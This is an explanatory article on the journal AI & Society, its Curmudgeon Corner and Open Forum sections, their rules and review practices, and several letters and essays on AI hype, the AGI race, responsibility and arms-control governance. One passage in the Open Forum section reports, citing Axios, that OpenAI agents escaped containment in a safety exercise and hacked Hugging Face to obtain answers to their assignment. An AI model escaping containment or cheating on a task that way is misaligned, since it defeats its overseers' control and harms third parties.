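# Curmudgeon Corner and Open Forum: opinion and debate on AI in the journal AI & Society

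## The journal, its two sections and how a piece gets published

AI & Society is an academic journal about how computing and artificial intelligence affect people, work and culture. Springer launched it in 1986, and its authors come from philosophy, law, the arts and the social sciences as well as computer science. Much of the journal's debate about AI appears in two sections. Curmudgeon Corner prints short, opinionated letters to the editor, and Open Forum prints longer essays and studies on the social effects of technology. Citations to the two sections look the same, but the sections differ a good deal in length, in what the editors want from an author, and in who checks the work before it appears.

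### Origins and outlook

The journal grew out of a British debate about automation at work. Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist, was the architect of the Lucas Workers' Plan of 1976, in which employees of an aerospace company proposed socially useful products they could make instead of losing their jobs. Karamjit Gill, the journal's founding editor, ran a centre at Brighton on the social and educational uses of knowledge engineering, which means writing programs that encode what experts know. He spent 1985–86 on sabbatical at the Greater London Enterprise Board, where Cooley was executive director. In *Architect or Bee?*, an editorial named after Cooley's best-known book, Gill (2016) recounted how the plan's ideas led to the journal.

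Cooley sponsored a research trip to the United States and introduced Gill to Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had attacked the practice of handing human judgement over to machines in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The idea for the journal took shape at a seminar Gill gave at the MIT Media Lab, organised by Bob Lawler. Weizenbaum backed a journal based in Europe, as did Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI who believed in it much more firmly than Weizenbaum did. Gill's working title was "Knowledge and Society", and Jamie Cameron, who was setting up Springer's London office, suggested AI & Society instead. The journal first launched in July 1986 and then in North America in 1987, which probably explains why it has at different times given both years as its founding date.

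Cooley and Gill called their approach human-centred. They wanted people to supply the judgement and machines the calculation, and they objected to Taylorism, the management method that breaks skilled work into prescribed steps. Their argument relies heavily on tacit knowledge, what a skilled worker knows but cannot fully put into words. If part of a skill is tacit, no one can transfer all of it to a program. Cooley therefore worried about more than lost jobs. He thought that once managers treated experience as data, the worker's judgement would shrink to calculation and the worker would become an appendage of the machine.

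Suspicion of AI hype, meaning claims about AI's present or near-future abilities that go beyond the evidence, was there from the start. Gill (2016), in *Machines calculate, humans make judgements*, explained the journal's title as a reply to the exaggerated claims that AI's "high priests" made for their machines in the 1980s, and to the claim, popular with politicians at the time, that there was no such thing as society. Not all the founders were sceptics. Gill's list includes Weizenbaum and Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who argued that computers could not reproduce human skill, but also Alan Bundy and Margaret Boden, who worked in AI research. In the same editorial, Gill accepted that AI technologies pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The two concerns are in tension, because someone who thinks the claims for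 AI are inflated has, other things equal, less reason to fear a machine that outwits humanity. Gill did not try to reconcile them.

Commerce is a third concern and has recently become prominent. Richard Ennals, another founding editor, had managed research in the Alvey programme, the British government's 1980s push into advanced computing. He argued that AI had passed from exploration to exploitation once it left the laboratory, and that banks had let themselves be driven by systems they did not understand. In *A tribute to Richard Ennals*, a 2025 editorial, the founding editorial team repeated these points with approval and called for a new public debate to clear up the confusion that technical arguments had caused among entrepreneurs and journalists.

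People around the journal disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe, as an editorial exchange from 2023 shows. *Artificial thinking and doomsday projections* (White, Brandt and colleagues, 2023), which belongs to neither Curmudgeon Corner nor Open Forum, discusses warnings from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that self-aware systems could end civilisation, and Dan Hendrycks, who expects competition to favour AI systems that protect themselves. Jeffrey White, who edited the journal's Student Forum, pressed these fears. Dietrich Brandt was more troubled by automated finance that runs too fast for anyone to follow, and proposed an international AI safety foundation modelled on aviation. Larry Stapleton, a self-described "AI centrist", expected regulation to cope. Jan Söffner saw the danger in mistaking what language models do for thinking, and even counted alignment, the effort to fit AI to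 human values, among the problems, because people adapt to their machines at least as much as the machines adapt to them. Nobody in the exchange dismissed the fear of catastrophe outright, but three of the four preferred to discuss more immediate concerns.

### What each section is for

AI & Society has four parts, according to a copy of the journal's description that the article index Paperity stored in June 2026: Research, Open Forum, Curmudgeon Corner, and Reviews, which include both surveys of a field and book reviews. Research articles are the standard scholarly papers, which the journal used to label "Main Paper" or "Original". The editors expect them to use sound methods and make a significant contribution to knowledge.

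The editor explains the purpose of Curmudgeon Corner in a short note at the end of its articles. The editor writes that the drive for superhuman intelligence promises benefits but also raises "deep concerns of existential risk", so dialogue between technology and society needs to continue. The section's core question is "What is it to be human in the age of the AI machine?" The same note, word for word, closes *The new AI spring* (Maclure, 2020) and *Deepfakes, Simone Weil, and the concept of reading* (Kraaijeveld, 2024), although ChatGPT came out between the two. The question is Cooley's old one about people and machines, with superintelligence as a new reason to ask it. It does not commit contributors to any view of how likely a catastrophe is.

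Open Forum papers are normally 8,000 words long, a fifth shorter than Research articles and five to eight times as long as Curmudgeon letters. The editors want contributions that build on existing research and pay close attention to foundational works and comparable current studies. The table gives the rules as of June 2026, and uses an earlier rule where the June 2026 description doesn't cover a point.

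| | Curmudgeon Corner | Open Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Normal length | 1,000 to 1,500 words | 8,000 words |
| References | Three at most | No limit given; detailed engagement with the literature expected |
| Co-authors | Two at most | No limit given; four in the rules of about 2024 |
| Abstract and keywords | None | Usual for a full-length article |
| Subsections | None | Allowed |
| Style | A clear claim in a distinctive voice, somewhat combative | Balance and nuance on controversial themes, with a strong central message |
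| Who reviews | The Editorial Board | Outside referees in the rules of about 2024; no reviewer named in 2026 |
| Text from language models | Strongly discouraged beyond grammar and translation | The same |

The last row is stricter than the publisher's general policy. In *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026), a summary dated August 2026, the publisher permits uses of AI that it classes as low-risk and assistive. These include polishing an author's language, suggesting how to structure parts of a manuscript and comparing methodological options, as long as the tool adds no new intellectual content and a human remains accountable. The publisher would therefore let an author use a chatbot to propose the order of an essay, while the journal advises against this but does not ban it. The advice arguably matters most for Curmudgeon Corner, because a letter with three references and no data has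 little to offer apart from its author's own voice and reasoning.

### How the rules changed

Springer's site has an older, undated page, AI & Society's *Guidelines for contributors to the Curmudgeon Corner*, which sets a target of 1,000 words and a maximum of 2,000. The editors preferred no references, but asked contributors who felt they needed some to keep to the one or two most useful to a non-specialist. The maximum has since fallen to 1,500 words, and up to three references are now allowed. Maclure cited ten works, more than either version allows.

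The editors' advice on tone has also become more combative. In the earlier guidelines, they asked for a passionate, well-informed critique in an informal style, and told authors to explain why they cared about the topic and to be "authentic, credible, and compelling". By June 2026 they were recommending a clear claim and a "slightly combative or contrarian edge". The current advice gives authors a reason to put a view more sharply than the evidence allows, so the force of a recent Curmudgeon letter is a poor guide to how confident its author is, let alone how confident a reader should be.

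Open Forum, by contrast, became stricter. A version of its page from about 2024, which quotes the journal's impact factor for 2023, said the section might include strategic ideas, critical reviews and the possible implications of current research for society. Two years later the editors of AI & Society were asking for "balance, nuance, informed scholarship and insight" on controversial themes, and they had given reviews a separate part of the journal. The description also no longer included two older categories, the Student Forum for emerging researchers and Network papers, which research groups of up to ten authors could submit. Pieces from before these changes are best judged by the looser rules under which they were written.

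### Who reviews what

The Editorial Board reviews the letters in Curmudgeon Corner, according to the guidelines on Springer's site and both versions of the journal's description. This means that the journal's own board assesses a submission, whereas in peer review, in the usual sense, the editors send it to outside specialists before they decide.

Outside referees probably still assess Open Forum articles, although AI & Society no longer states that these articles are peer reviewed. In its description from about 2024, the journal said that Main, Open Forum and Network papers went through peer review. The June 2026 description lacks that sentence. In it, the journal still calls its scholarly articles refereed and names the Editorial Board as reviewer only for Curmudgeon letters and book reviews. If the board alone also reviewed Open Forum articles, one would expect the editors to say so there.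 Most likely, they dropped the sentence about peer review when they rewrote the text around it.

AI & Society's *Notes for Reviewers*, also on the publisher's site, sets out the questions referees answer about a paper. Referees assess whether it gives a critical overview of current research and contributes to that research, whether its theory and method are clear and its argument coherent, and whether its conclusions follow from the discussion. They also assess whether the author has applied the proposed method in a practical setting and evaluated the findings, and whether the references are adequate. They then recommend acceptance, acceptance with minor changes, major revision or rejection, and choose whether to sign the report that goes to the author.

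Most of this could not apply to a Curmudgeon letter. No one can give a critical overview of a field in 1,500 words with three references, and a letter of opinion has no method to test. The board must use other criteria, presumably whether the piece is interesting, competent and civil enough to print. This does screen letters, but it does not establish that a specialist has checked the factual claims.

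Readers also shouldn't make too much of peer review in Open Forum. The review questions suit empirical studies better than philosophical essays, for which several may have no answer. Under the rules of about 2024, authors could propose reviewers for their own work if they supplied the reviewers' affiliations and email addresses. Letting authors propose reviewers is common in academic publishing and gives them some influence over who judges their work. The journal also reported a median of nine days from submission to first decision. That is very quick for outside review, so the figure probably reflects many submissions that the editors rejected without sending them out, and readers can infer little from it about how long a full review takes or how careful it is.

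### Eight weeks of contents in 2024

The 45 items that the journal put online between 25 July and 19 September 2024 show how these rules worked in practice.

| Label | Items | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| Open Forum | 27 | 15 |
| Curmudgeon Corner | 8 | 0 |
| Main Paper | 5 | 4 |
| Correction | 3 | 2 |
| Student Forum | 1 | 1 |
| Book Review | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 22 |

Open Forum made up 60 per cent of the list in that period and outnumbered the main papers by more than five to one. The label covered very different kinds of work. One team analysed emotions in tweets about earthquakes, another ran a statistical study of how personalised recommendations affect people's intentions to buy green products, and a legal scholar asked what criminal law could do about existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual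 tasks. A reader can tell from the label roughly how long a piece is and that it probably had referees, but has to look at the article to find out whether it contains any data.

The journal published about one Curmudgeon letter a week. Seven of the eight had one author and the other had two, all within the limit on co-authors. The letters' subjects ranged from AI in job applications to the regulation of video games made with generative AI.

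None of the eight Curmudgeon letters was open access, compared with 15 of the 27 Open Forum articles. This is unlikely to be chance, because if each letter had had the same odds of being open as an Open Forum article in that list, all eight would have been paywalled only about once in 650 tries. In a journal that mixes open and closed articles, authors or their institutions normally pay to make a piece free to read, and universities and funders may be willing to pay for research but not for a letter of opinion. The result is a little perverse, since the section with the plainest prose and the widest intended audience was the one that people without a library subscription could not read on the publisher's site. They could not read an abstract either, because Curmudgeon letters do not have one, so a striking title can circulate widely without the argument meant to support it.

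Authors can get round the paywall by posting a copy elsewhere. Kraaijeveld, whose letter is one of the eight, put it in PhilArchive, a free archive of philosophy papers. The letter is a good example of the form, with one author, no abstract, no subsections and two works cited, one of them an earlier article by Kraaijeveld in the same journal. The journal received it on 4 July 2024, accepted it on 22 July and put it online on 9 August, 36 days after receiving it. The argument starts from an essay by the French philosopher Simone Weil, who held that people "read" meanings into appearances much as they read a letter, and that attention and practice can change what they read. Kraaijeveld concluded that regulation will never remove all deepfakes (realistic but fabricated videos or images), so people must train themselves to read unreality in them.

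The letter offers reasoning but no evidence on whether people can learn to do this, and the format leaves little room for any. It is also gentle, more reflective than polemical, so the contrarian tone that the editors now recommend was clearly not required in 2024.

It is hard to tell whether the proportions of 2024 still hold, because the computer science bibliography dblp lists authors, titles and page ranges without section labels (*AI & Society, Volume 40*, 2025). The journal has grown. Gill's tribute to Cooley, which went online in late August 2016, began on page 435 of that year's volume, whereas *Frozen in the current paradigm* (Rega, 2026), in the April 2026 issue, began on page 4195. Rega's article is two pages long, about right for a Curmudgeon letter, but a book review or an editorial can be just as short, and the article's entries in the citation databases Scopus and Web of Science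 don't include its section. A reader has to open the article to see the section label above its title.

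## What Curmudgeon Corner authors have argued about AI

Curmudgeon letters share a format, but their views on AI vary. In the summer of 2024, Kraaijeveld advised people to train themselves to see through deepfakes, while Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama asked in their title why academics should not be more tolerant of ChatGPT in scholarly writing. The journal's editors now mostly discourage that use. The letters on hype, risk and responsibility are more critical, sometimes of AI and sometimes of the companies and governments that build it.

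### Hype and the deflationary view

An "AI spring" is a revival of money and enthusiasm for AI. Maclure's letter on the revival of the 2010s is subtitled "a deflationary view", meaning that AI's abilities or dangers are smaller or more ordinary than people commonly claim. Maclure consulted its online sources in August 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. The letter joined a debate about machines that far surpass human intelligence, citing Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and David Chalmers, who had all written about them at length, and Hubert Dreyfus's classic sceptical book, *What Computers Can't Do*. Maclure, a philosopher, evidently combines doubts about superintelligence with worry about ordinary software. McGill University lists later interviews with Maclure that include one on the premature use of chatbots in mental health care and another on how a new version of ChatGPT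 produces hate and disinformation on command.

Sceptics of that period relied on several different claims, some of which have held up better than others. It would be unfair to attribute any one of them to Maclure based only on a subtitle, but anyone who takes a deflationary view at the end of 2026 has to defend them.

The claim that has aged worst is that AI systems are narrow, each good at only one task. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, once asked an early ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter and got what he called an "idiotic" answer. Gahrn-Andersen (2025), in *Beyond symbol processing*, retold the story along with Floridi's warning that such errors are like newly discovered security holes, which engineers close once they know about them. Current models answer the question easily. AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In a short piece in the journal's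 2025 volume, Quan-Hoang Vuong and Manh-Tung Ho asked whether AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that solves olympiad geometry problems, was the beginning of the end for mathematics education. AI has since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so arguments that downplay AI by listing what it can't do will probably need frequent revision.

Some authors also argue that AI systems have no real understanding, whatever they can do. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi described AI as successful agency without intelligence. He argued that AI is a true revolution in how people create and control agency, and that anyone who denies this is wrong, but that it does not lead to the singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human reach. He called such scenarios "at best distracting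 and at worst irresponsible". Gahrn-Andersen, who works on culture and language at the University of Southern Denmark, attributes the gap between language models and human thought to the models' lack of a body.

New achievements do little to weaken this position, because its defenders can always say that the machine succeeded without understanding. But if a lack of intelligence limits what a system can do, each new success is evidence against the claim that AI lacks it. If there is no such limit, the claim may be true and important for philosophy, but it is no reason to worry less about danger, since a program that breaks into a computer network does the same harm whether or not it understands networks.

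The sceptical claim that has held up best concerns the speed of future growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a full-length article in another journal, Thorstad (2024) disputed the prediction that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argued that this prediction rests on assumptions about growth that its leading philosophical defenders have not adequately supported. Even spectacular results in mathematics don't refute that argument, because a system can reach a high level of ability without then improving ever faster. But such results make the argument less comforting, because a machine that is already very capable needs less further growth to be dangerous.

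Gahrn-Andersen's three-page piece looks like a Curmudgeon letter but may well be an editorial. It opens its issue, as Gill's editorial does in dblp's listing of the February 2025 issue. The short opinion pieces in that volume are mostly grouped together further back.

### Risk and the race for AGI

In September 2024 Elio Quiroga Rodríguez, writing as a European with strongly antimilitarist convictions, criticised one of the most widely read forecasts of AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* that June. The essay contains an argument about national security that goes roughly like this:

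1. AI that can do the work of AI researchers is plausible by about 2027.
2. Many copies of it, working on AI, could squeeze years of progress into a year or less and so produce superintelligence.
3. A state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage over a state without it.
4. American laboratories protect their methods and models so badly that China could steal both.
5. If China drew level or went ahead, an authoritarian government could come to dominate the world, and a close race would leave neither side time to make the technology safe.

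Aschenbrenner concluded that AI laboratories need far tighter security, that the United States and its allies must keep a clear lead, and that the US government will end up directing AI development, much as it directed the development of the atomic bomb.

In the letter, Quiroga Rodríguez calls the essay essential reading by one of the best-informed people in the industry, and objects mainly to the direction it takes towards the end. The objection draws on the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, who argues that Western institutions present their own knowledge as universal when it reflects the interests of Western elites, and that they make other kinds of knowledge invisible. Santos proposes recognising the knowledge of people whom colonialism pushed aside and sharing power with them.

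Quiroga Rodríguez then applied this analysis to Aschenbrenner, arguing that putting national security above everything means thinking in terms of competition, control and domination, and that treating AGI as a means of keeping the United States on top continues a colonial habit. According to the letter, decisions would pass from democratic bodies to military and technocratic ones. AI trained mainly in America would carry American values, Europe would come to depend on technology and rules made elsewhere, and the gap between rich and poor countries would widen. Quiroga Rodríguez wanted AGI to be a global effort instead, with rules that reflect the priorities of all communities and states giving up some sovereignty for the common good, as members of the European Union have done.

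None of this contradicts any of the five steps. A reader could accept everything Santos wrote about Western knowledge and still believe that superintelligence would decide wars and that the laboratories are easy to steal from. Quiroga Rodríguez called the emphasis on security excessive but did not say which of Aschenbrenner's estimates was too high. The letter mentions China only as the rival Aschenbrenner wants America to stay ahead of, and does not discuss what China might do with AGI.

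The argument is weakest where it moves from criticism to proposing a global project. Such a project would need a way to deal with a member that secretly went ahead alone, and Aschenbrenner had already argued that this problem is fatal. He thought a treaty would be very unstable around the time of superintelligence because a few months' lead might be permanent, which would tempt every party to break out. The European Union is a poor guide to such a project because its members gave up sovereignty gradually, under shared courts, and none could have gained control of the others by leaving early.

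The letter also contains errors about Aschenbrenner and his essay. Quiroga Rodríguez credited Aschenbrenner with executive positions at OpenAI, where he was a researcher. He also found it surprising that someone so young from a "neocapitalist environment" would hand power to the state, and suggested that Aschenbrenner was probably not fully aware of doing so. But Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to the subject, arguing that a company chief with sole command of superintelligence would face fewer checks than an elected government. Quiroga Rodríguez also claimed that the essay never considers benefits for the rest of humanity, but Aschenbrenner proposed an alliance of democracies and an offer to share peaceful uses more widely, modelled on the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. Quiroga Rodríguez's complaint still holds in a narrower form, because sharing on terms set in Washington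 is not the shared power he had in mind.

The letter fails as a reply to the security argument because it objects to the politics without refuting the premises. Yet it contains the beginnings of two better replies, neither of which relies on Santos. First, Aschenbrenner treats an American lead as safe for America's allies, but for a European, depending on a single foreign power for the most important technology of the century is also a security risk. Quiroga Rodríguez said as much before leaving it "for debate" whether the EU should build its own capability. Second, a race can be self-fulfilling. If the United States announces that it seeks a decisive advantage, China has a strong reason to hurry, and the danger in the fifth step becomes partly the result of Aschenbrenner's own advice. The letter's complaint about a vision of the world dominated by confrontation comes close to this point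 but doesn't develop it.

### Responsibility and the people behind the systems

Quiroga Rodríguez worried about which governments would control AI. Other letter writers have asked who is responsible for AI systems already in use, and whether talk of intelligent machines hides those people.

In *Time to re-humanize algorithmic systems*, a letter from the University of Helsinki's Centre for Consumer Society Research, Ruckenstein (2022) argued that research on AI needs to make people the main characters. Ruckenstein contrasted this with the work of the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who followed the matsutake mushroom around the world to tell a story in which they are not. In AI research, Ruckenstein argued, the human point of view has become as unfamiliar as the mushroom's. Optimists marvel at machines that win at Go, and pessimists describe algorithms as an outside force that has already captured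 society. In Ruckenstein's view, both leave out the people who design and promote the systems, gather and label the data, and spend hours adjusting their own work to fit. Ruckenstein's group avoids the term "artificial intelligence" because it suggests a power that works without human involvement.

The evidence is a list of the group's own projects, including studies of content moderators' ideas about a good AI system, social workers who use algorithmic decision aids, prisoners who train AI, and staff who supervise chatbots that appear to run by themselves. Only one project comes with a finding. In MyData, a Finnish campaign to give people more control over their data, developers set out to put humans at the centre but often ended up designing loops that tied people more efficiently to the technology. This result counts against careless use of "human-centred", the founders' own term for their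 approach.

The argument in Ruckenstein's letter is weakest where she draws a conclusion about what AI can do from a fact about how people make it. She wanted to challenge the idea that machines "could or should ever work autonomously", but the hidden labour behind AI doesn't show that they can't or shouldn't. Thousands of people may label data for a system that then acts for hours with nobody watching, and whether it should do so depends on how reliable it is and what is at stake. She also treats it as settled that machines can sort and classify but "cannot feel or make sense of life". Whether or not AI can feel, it now does more than sort and classify. Her historical point holds up much better. When a company says that the algorithm decided, some person chose to install it, and an inquiry can find out who.

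One popular way to make such inquiries easier is to publish the algorithm. Joshua Brand, who worked on AI ethics as a doctoral researcher at Télécom Paris, rejected this in the letter *The misdirected approach of open source algorithms* (2022). Brand's related writing suggests that a better approach would aim at explanation. *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI* argues that explanations matter morally because they let people justify what they do in important situations, which makes it possible to hold them responsible and so keeps humans in control. Brand and Nannini went further in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023), treating explainability as a moral duty that goes beyond anyone's legal rights.

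Published code does fall short of that standard. Someone turned down by a bank can't find the reason in several thousand lines of code, and if the system uses machine learning, the code may not even contain the rule, which is in numbers the system learned from data. But auditors, rival engineers and journalists can test an open system and catch faults that the company's own explanation would leave out. Openness is therefore insufficient by Brand's standard without necessarily being misdirected.

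*Justifiability and AI*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual methods of explaining an AI model's prediction build a second, simpler model to rationalise it afterwards, and so add little to anyone's understanding of the first. It also argues that trust doesn't require understanding, since people have relied on paracetamol for decades although scientists still don't fully know how it works. The paracetamol example doesn't quite apply to Brand's argument, which is about responsibility more than trust. The point about rationalising does apply, because an official who repeats an explanation that isn't the real basis of a decision hasn't justified the decision.

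The most recent of these letters, *The algorithm that hates for our own good* (Mahr 2025), is also about responsibility, in this case for the software that removes posts from social media. Mahr mainly argued that platforms have mistaken moderation for governance, because in real governance someone answers when things go wrong. When a platform wrongly deletes a post, the user gets an automated apology for "our" mistake, and no one can say whether "our" refers to a contractor in Manila, a developer in California or a set of training data. Mahr wanted people to call the practice automated governance, scrutinize it as closely as courts and legislatures, and ask whether some forms of it should exist at all.

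The letter relies largely on examples: an activist's words are flagged because she quotes a slur in protest, safety filters hide a queer forum, and misogyny gets through because it is ironic. These examples are plausible, but Mahr cited no sources for them and didn't indicate how often such errors happen. Mahr also said that machine learning could map how moderation errors affect different groups, which would provide the evidence that the letter's opening paragraphs lack.

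Mahr considered the defence of automation that billions of posts are too many for human reviewers, and answered that scale is "a business choice". This answer is the part of the argument most open to attack, because breaking a giant platform into a hundred smaller ones would reduce the number of posts each company handles, but not the total. Small communities can often moderate themselves, which supports Mahr's case, but many would lack the money or the will, and the people whom abuse drives offline would suffer the consequences. The letter also leaves out the law. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, platforms above a certain size must give reasons for removing content and must not leave appeals to automated systems alone, and the very largest must pay for independent audits. These rules may not work, but Mahr, writing from Germany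 in late 2025, described oversight as "a self-published audit" and should have explained why the Act falls short.

### What the short form does to an argument

The format lets authors respond quickly. Quiroga Rodríguez's letter was online about three and a half months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and the journal accepted Mahr's letter 15 days after receiving it, but Ruckenstein waited nine months. Authors can also write far outside their own specialism and ask questions that a research article would have to approach more cautiously. Mahr asks a good question, whether some automated moderation should exist at all, and reaches it in under two pages without first reviewing the literature on classifier accuracy.

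The short format also suits a thesis that fits in a title. The 2025 volume has many two- and three-page pieces, most of them probably Curmudgeon letters, judging by their length and position. In their titles, Rebecca Raper says "we do not need value-aligned AI, we need AI that is risk-averse", Deepak P calls AI safety "necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic", and Tim Christiaens demands "Nationalize AI!" Each position could be defended at length, but in three pages an author has room to state it and give the main reason for it, with little space for the case against.

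The pieces are weakest on evidence, partly because references are capped and partly because the writers used the few they had for ideas rather than facts a reader could check. Ruckenstein's letter has three references, all for concepts: Tsing's mushroom, a theory of anticipation and the phrase "algorithmic drama". It doesn't cite the group's own studies, which could have supported the argument. Quiroga Rodríguez cited Aschenbrenner and Santos, and Mahr cited nobody. None of these references supports a claim about how often something happens or how large an effect is.

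This weakens some arguments much more than others. Mahr's point that governance requires someone who answers for mistakes is about what governance means, so readers can judge it for themselves. But whether moderation software punishes activists more often than trolls is an empirical question, and readers have to look elsewhere for the answer. Neither the author nor the Editorial Board caught the mistake about Aschenbrenner's job at OpenAI, which was small but easy to check.

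## What Open Forum authors have argued about AI

Open Forum articles have room to report a study in full, or to raise objections and answer them. Five articles that the journal put online under this label between 6 August and 19 September 2024 differ widely in form. Two report ordinary research, one on how AI specialists communicate and one on political advocacy. Another is a policy analysis that draws on the history of arms control. The other two are essays, on criminal law and political philosophy, and are more like a Curmudgeon letter than like the interview study among the five. At least three of the five appeared in print in 2025.

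### Hype as a subject of research

Curmudgeon authors argued over whether AI deserves its reputation, while Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked how researchers cope with that reputation at work. For *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*, they interviewed 108 people who work on machine learning. Most had PhDs and taught or did research in higher education, according to a July 2024 project summary from the University of Notre Dame, *Communication challenges in the fast paced world of AI and machine learning*. The interviews took two years and produced nearly 100 hours of recordings, which Gallagher and graduate students searched for recurring themes.

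The researchers complained that news coverage inflates hopes and fears, and they blamed films such as *The Terminator* for some of the public's misunderstandings. They also described heavy pressure to publish. A few large conferences dominate the field, so people rush from one deadline to the next and put out papers with more errors. Many also make videos or post on social media about their work.

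The pressure to publish complicates the complaint about journalists, because a researcher who needs attention quickly has a motive to oversell. Gallagher's later book draws on more than 100 interviews, and the University of Pittsburgh Press says the hype it describes comes from both inside and outside the field. The interviews can't show how much comes from each side, because they record what academics say about their own profession. The article's abstract doesn't give the number of people who reported each problem. IBM, which sells AI, sponsors the laboratory that funded the project, though nothing suggests that this changed the findings.

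The interviewees' view of which fears are unrealistic also dates from 2024 or earlier. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have since escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. This is far less extreme than *The Terminator*, but a researcher who dismissed AI escaping human control as a Hollywood fantasy would need to reconsider.

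Pan, Goodnight and Zhang (2024), in *Game changer*, studied people trying to influence AI policy. They sorted testimony to the US Congress and AI manifestos from 2023 by topic, then used semantic network analysis to map which words and ideas tend to occur together. They found sharp divisions among several "pro-tech" and "pro-rights" groups. The pro-tech groups stressed innovation and economic benefits.

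This is useful evidence about public argument, though Congress chooses its witnesses and much advocacy happens elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, the campaign group Public Citizen counted 99 technology clients and 63 advocacy clients that lobbied on AI in 2023. Technology clients were about 16 per cent of the total, so the two categories together made up roughly a quarter. The rest came from finance and other industries, whose interests may not fit a division between technology and rights. The alliances have also shifted since 2023. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, on the right, have found common cause over data centres.

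### Arms control as a guide

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024) gives the fullest treatment of AI risk among the five. It starts from an experiment at a small American drug company, where researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, some of them known nerve agents. The article is about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that rapidly and irreversibly changes some area of social or economic life, even if it falls well short of AGI.

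The authors sorted ways of governing AI by who enforces the rules and when they step in.

| Stage | Professions and firms | States | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Guidelines for research, with ostracism for offenders | Caps on technology, with retaliation against states that don't enforce them | Inspection of AI development, with power to enforce limits |
| Proliferation | Norms about what to publish | Export controls and agreements not to spread the technology | A single organisation that controls the technology |
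| Deployment | Voluntary good practice | Licences and legal standards | International rules that countries may adopt into law |

This is also the clearest division of responsibility in the five articles. Professionals judge which research is dangerous and discipline one another, states make rules binding, and international bodies handle what states won't trust each other to do. Ordinary users have almost no duties. The authors suggest instead that developers might let users send requests to advanced systems without giving them a copy of the model.

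Which approach should take the lead depends on developers' incentives. If everyone wants a common standard and only needs to agree on one, professional norms may be enough. Biologists did something like this at Asilomar, California, in 1975, when they agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. But if each developer gains by cutting corners whatever the others do (a Prisoner's Dilemma), norms will fail and someone has to impose penalties. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this more likely for AI because it promises both military power and large profits. National standards have a similar weakness, since a country that restrains itself may fall behind.

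They therefore considered agreements among states, beginning with "NPT+", which is modelled on the type with the best historical record, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it and compensate the countries that go without. Great powers like such arrangements because they preserve the existing hierarchy, and because tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than inspecting laboratories. But NPT+ makes the world safe only if the powers that keep the technology eventually stop gaining from further risks. Nuclear powers reached that point once they could retaliate after any attack, because an extra warhead then added little. If a slightly better AI system is always worth the risk, limiting the number of powers that can take that risk only delays an accident.

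Combining limits on development with inspections would deal with that problem, but the authors found no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on an important military technology that had no substitute. They argued that the Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, the treaty had no inspections and the Soviet Union violated it. The United States likewise left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look workable.

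The historical argument is strong but somewhat too convenient. Once states have given up a weapon, it is easy to say that they never needed it much and to dismiss almost any successful treaty as irrelevant. The authors' own table lists the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for international inspection. They could reply that chemical weapons also had substitutes, but this would make their claim even harder to refute.

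Their better argument is close to Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties: a state that cheated its way to a decisive lead might be beyond retaliation. The article has no formal model, but a simple one shows how demanding inspection then becomes. Suppose a state gets R from keeping the treaty, P if others catch it cheating in time, and W if it cheats successfully, with W greater than R and R greater than P. If the chance of being caught in time is q, keeping the treaty pays better only when

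q > (W − R) / (W − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and W = 10, inspectors must catch at least 78 per cent of cheats in time. If W rises to 100, they must catch 98 per cent. The numbers are invented, but in general, the more decisive AI seems, the larger the share of cheats inspectors must catch.

Emery-Xu and colleagues revived an idea from the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed that an international authority control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. An international AI monopoly might control the supply of advanced chips instead. Its inspectors would only have to check whether anyone outside the organisation had the means to carry out a training run, not whether a particular run was permissible. To prevent abuse, the United States and China might each hold a digital key, and both keys would be needed to start any training run. Alternatively, the organisation might put its data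 centres where any great power could destroy them.

Controlling the supply of chips is less reliable than controlling uranium, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a system needs. If that requirement halved every six months, the rate the authors quote for computer vision, a training run in three years would need less than a fiftieth of today's computing power. The political objections are at least as serious. One state might capture the organisation, and poorer countries would have little reason to trust it. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* opposed consolidation altogether and argued for a wider network of institutions, with more access to standards bodies for low- and middle-income countries. That is probably a better way to govern civilian AI, but it wouldn't stop a military race, which the monopoly was meant to prevent.

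Emery-Xu and colleagues declined to choose among the three international options, saying it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. They predicted that excluded countries and firms with something to sell would both try to erode a regime like NPT+, and later events have supported their worries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave close allies nearly free access to advanced AI chips, put most other countries under quotas and shut out rivals such as China. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply, saying it burdened American firms and offended the countries under quotas.

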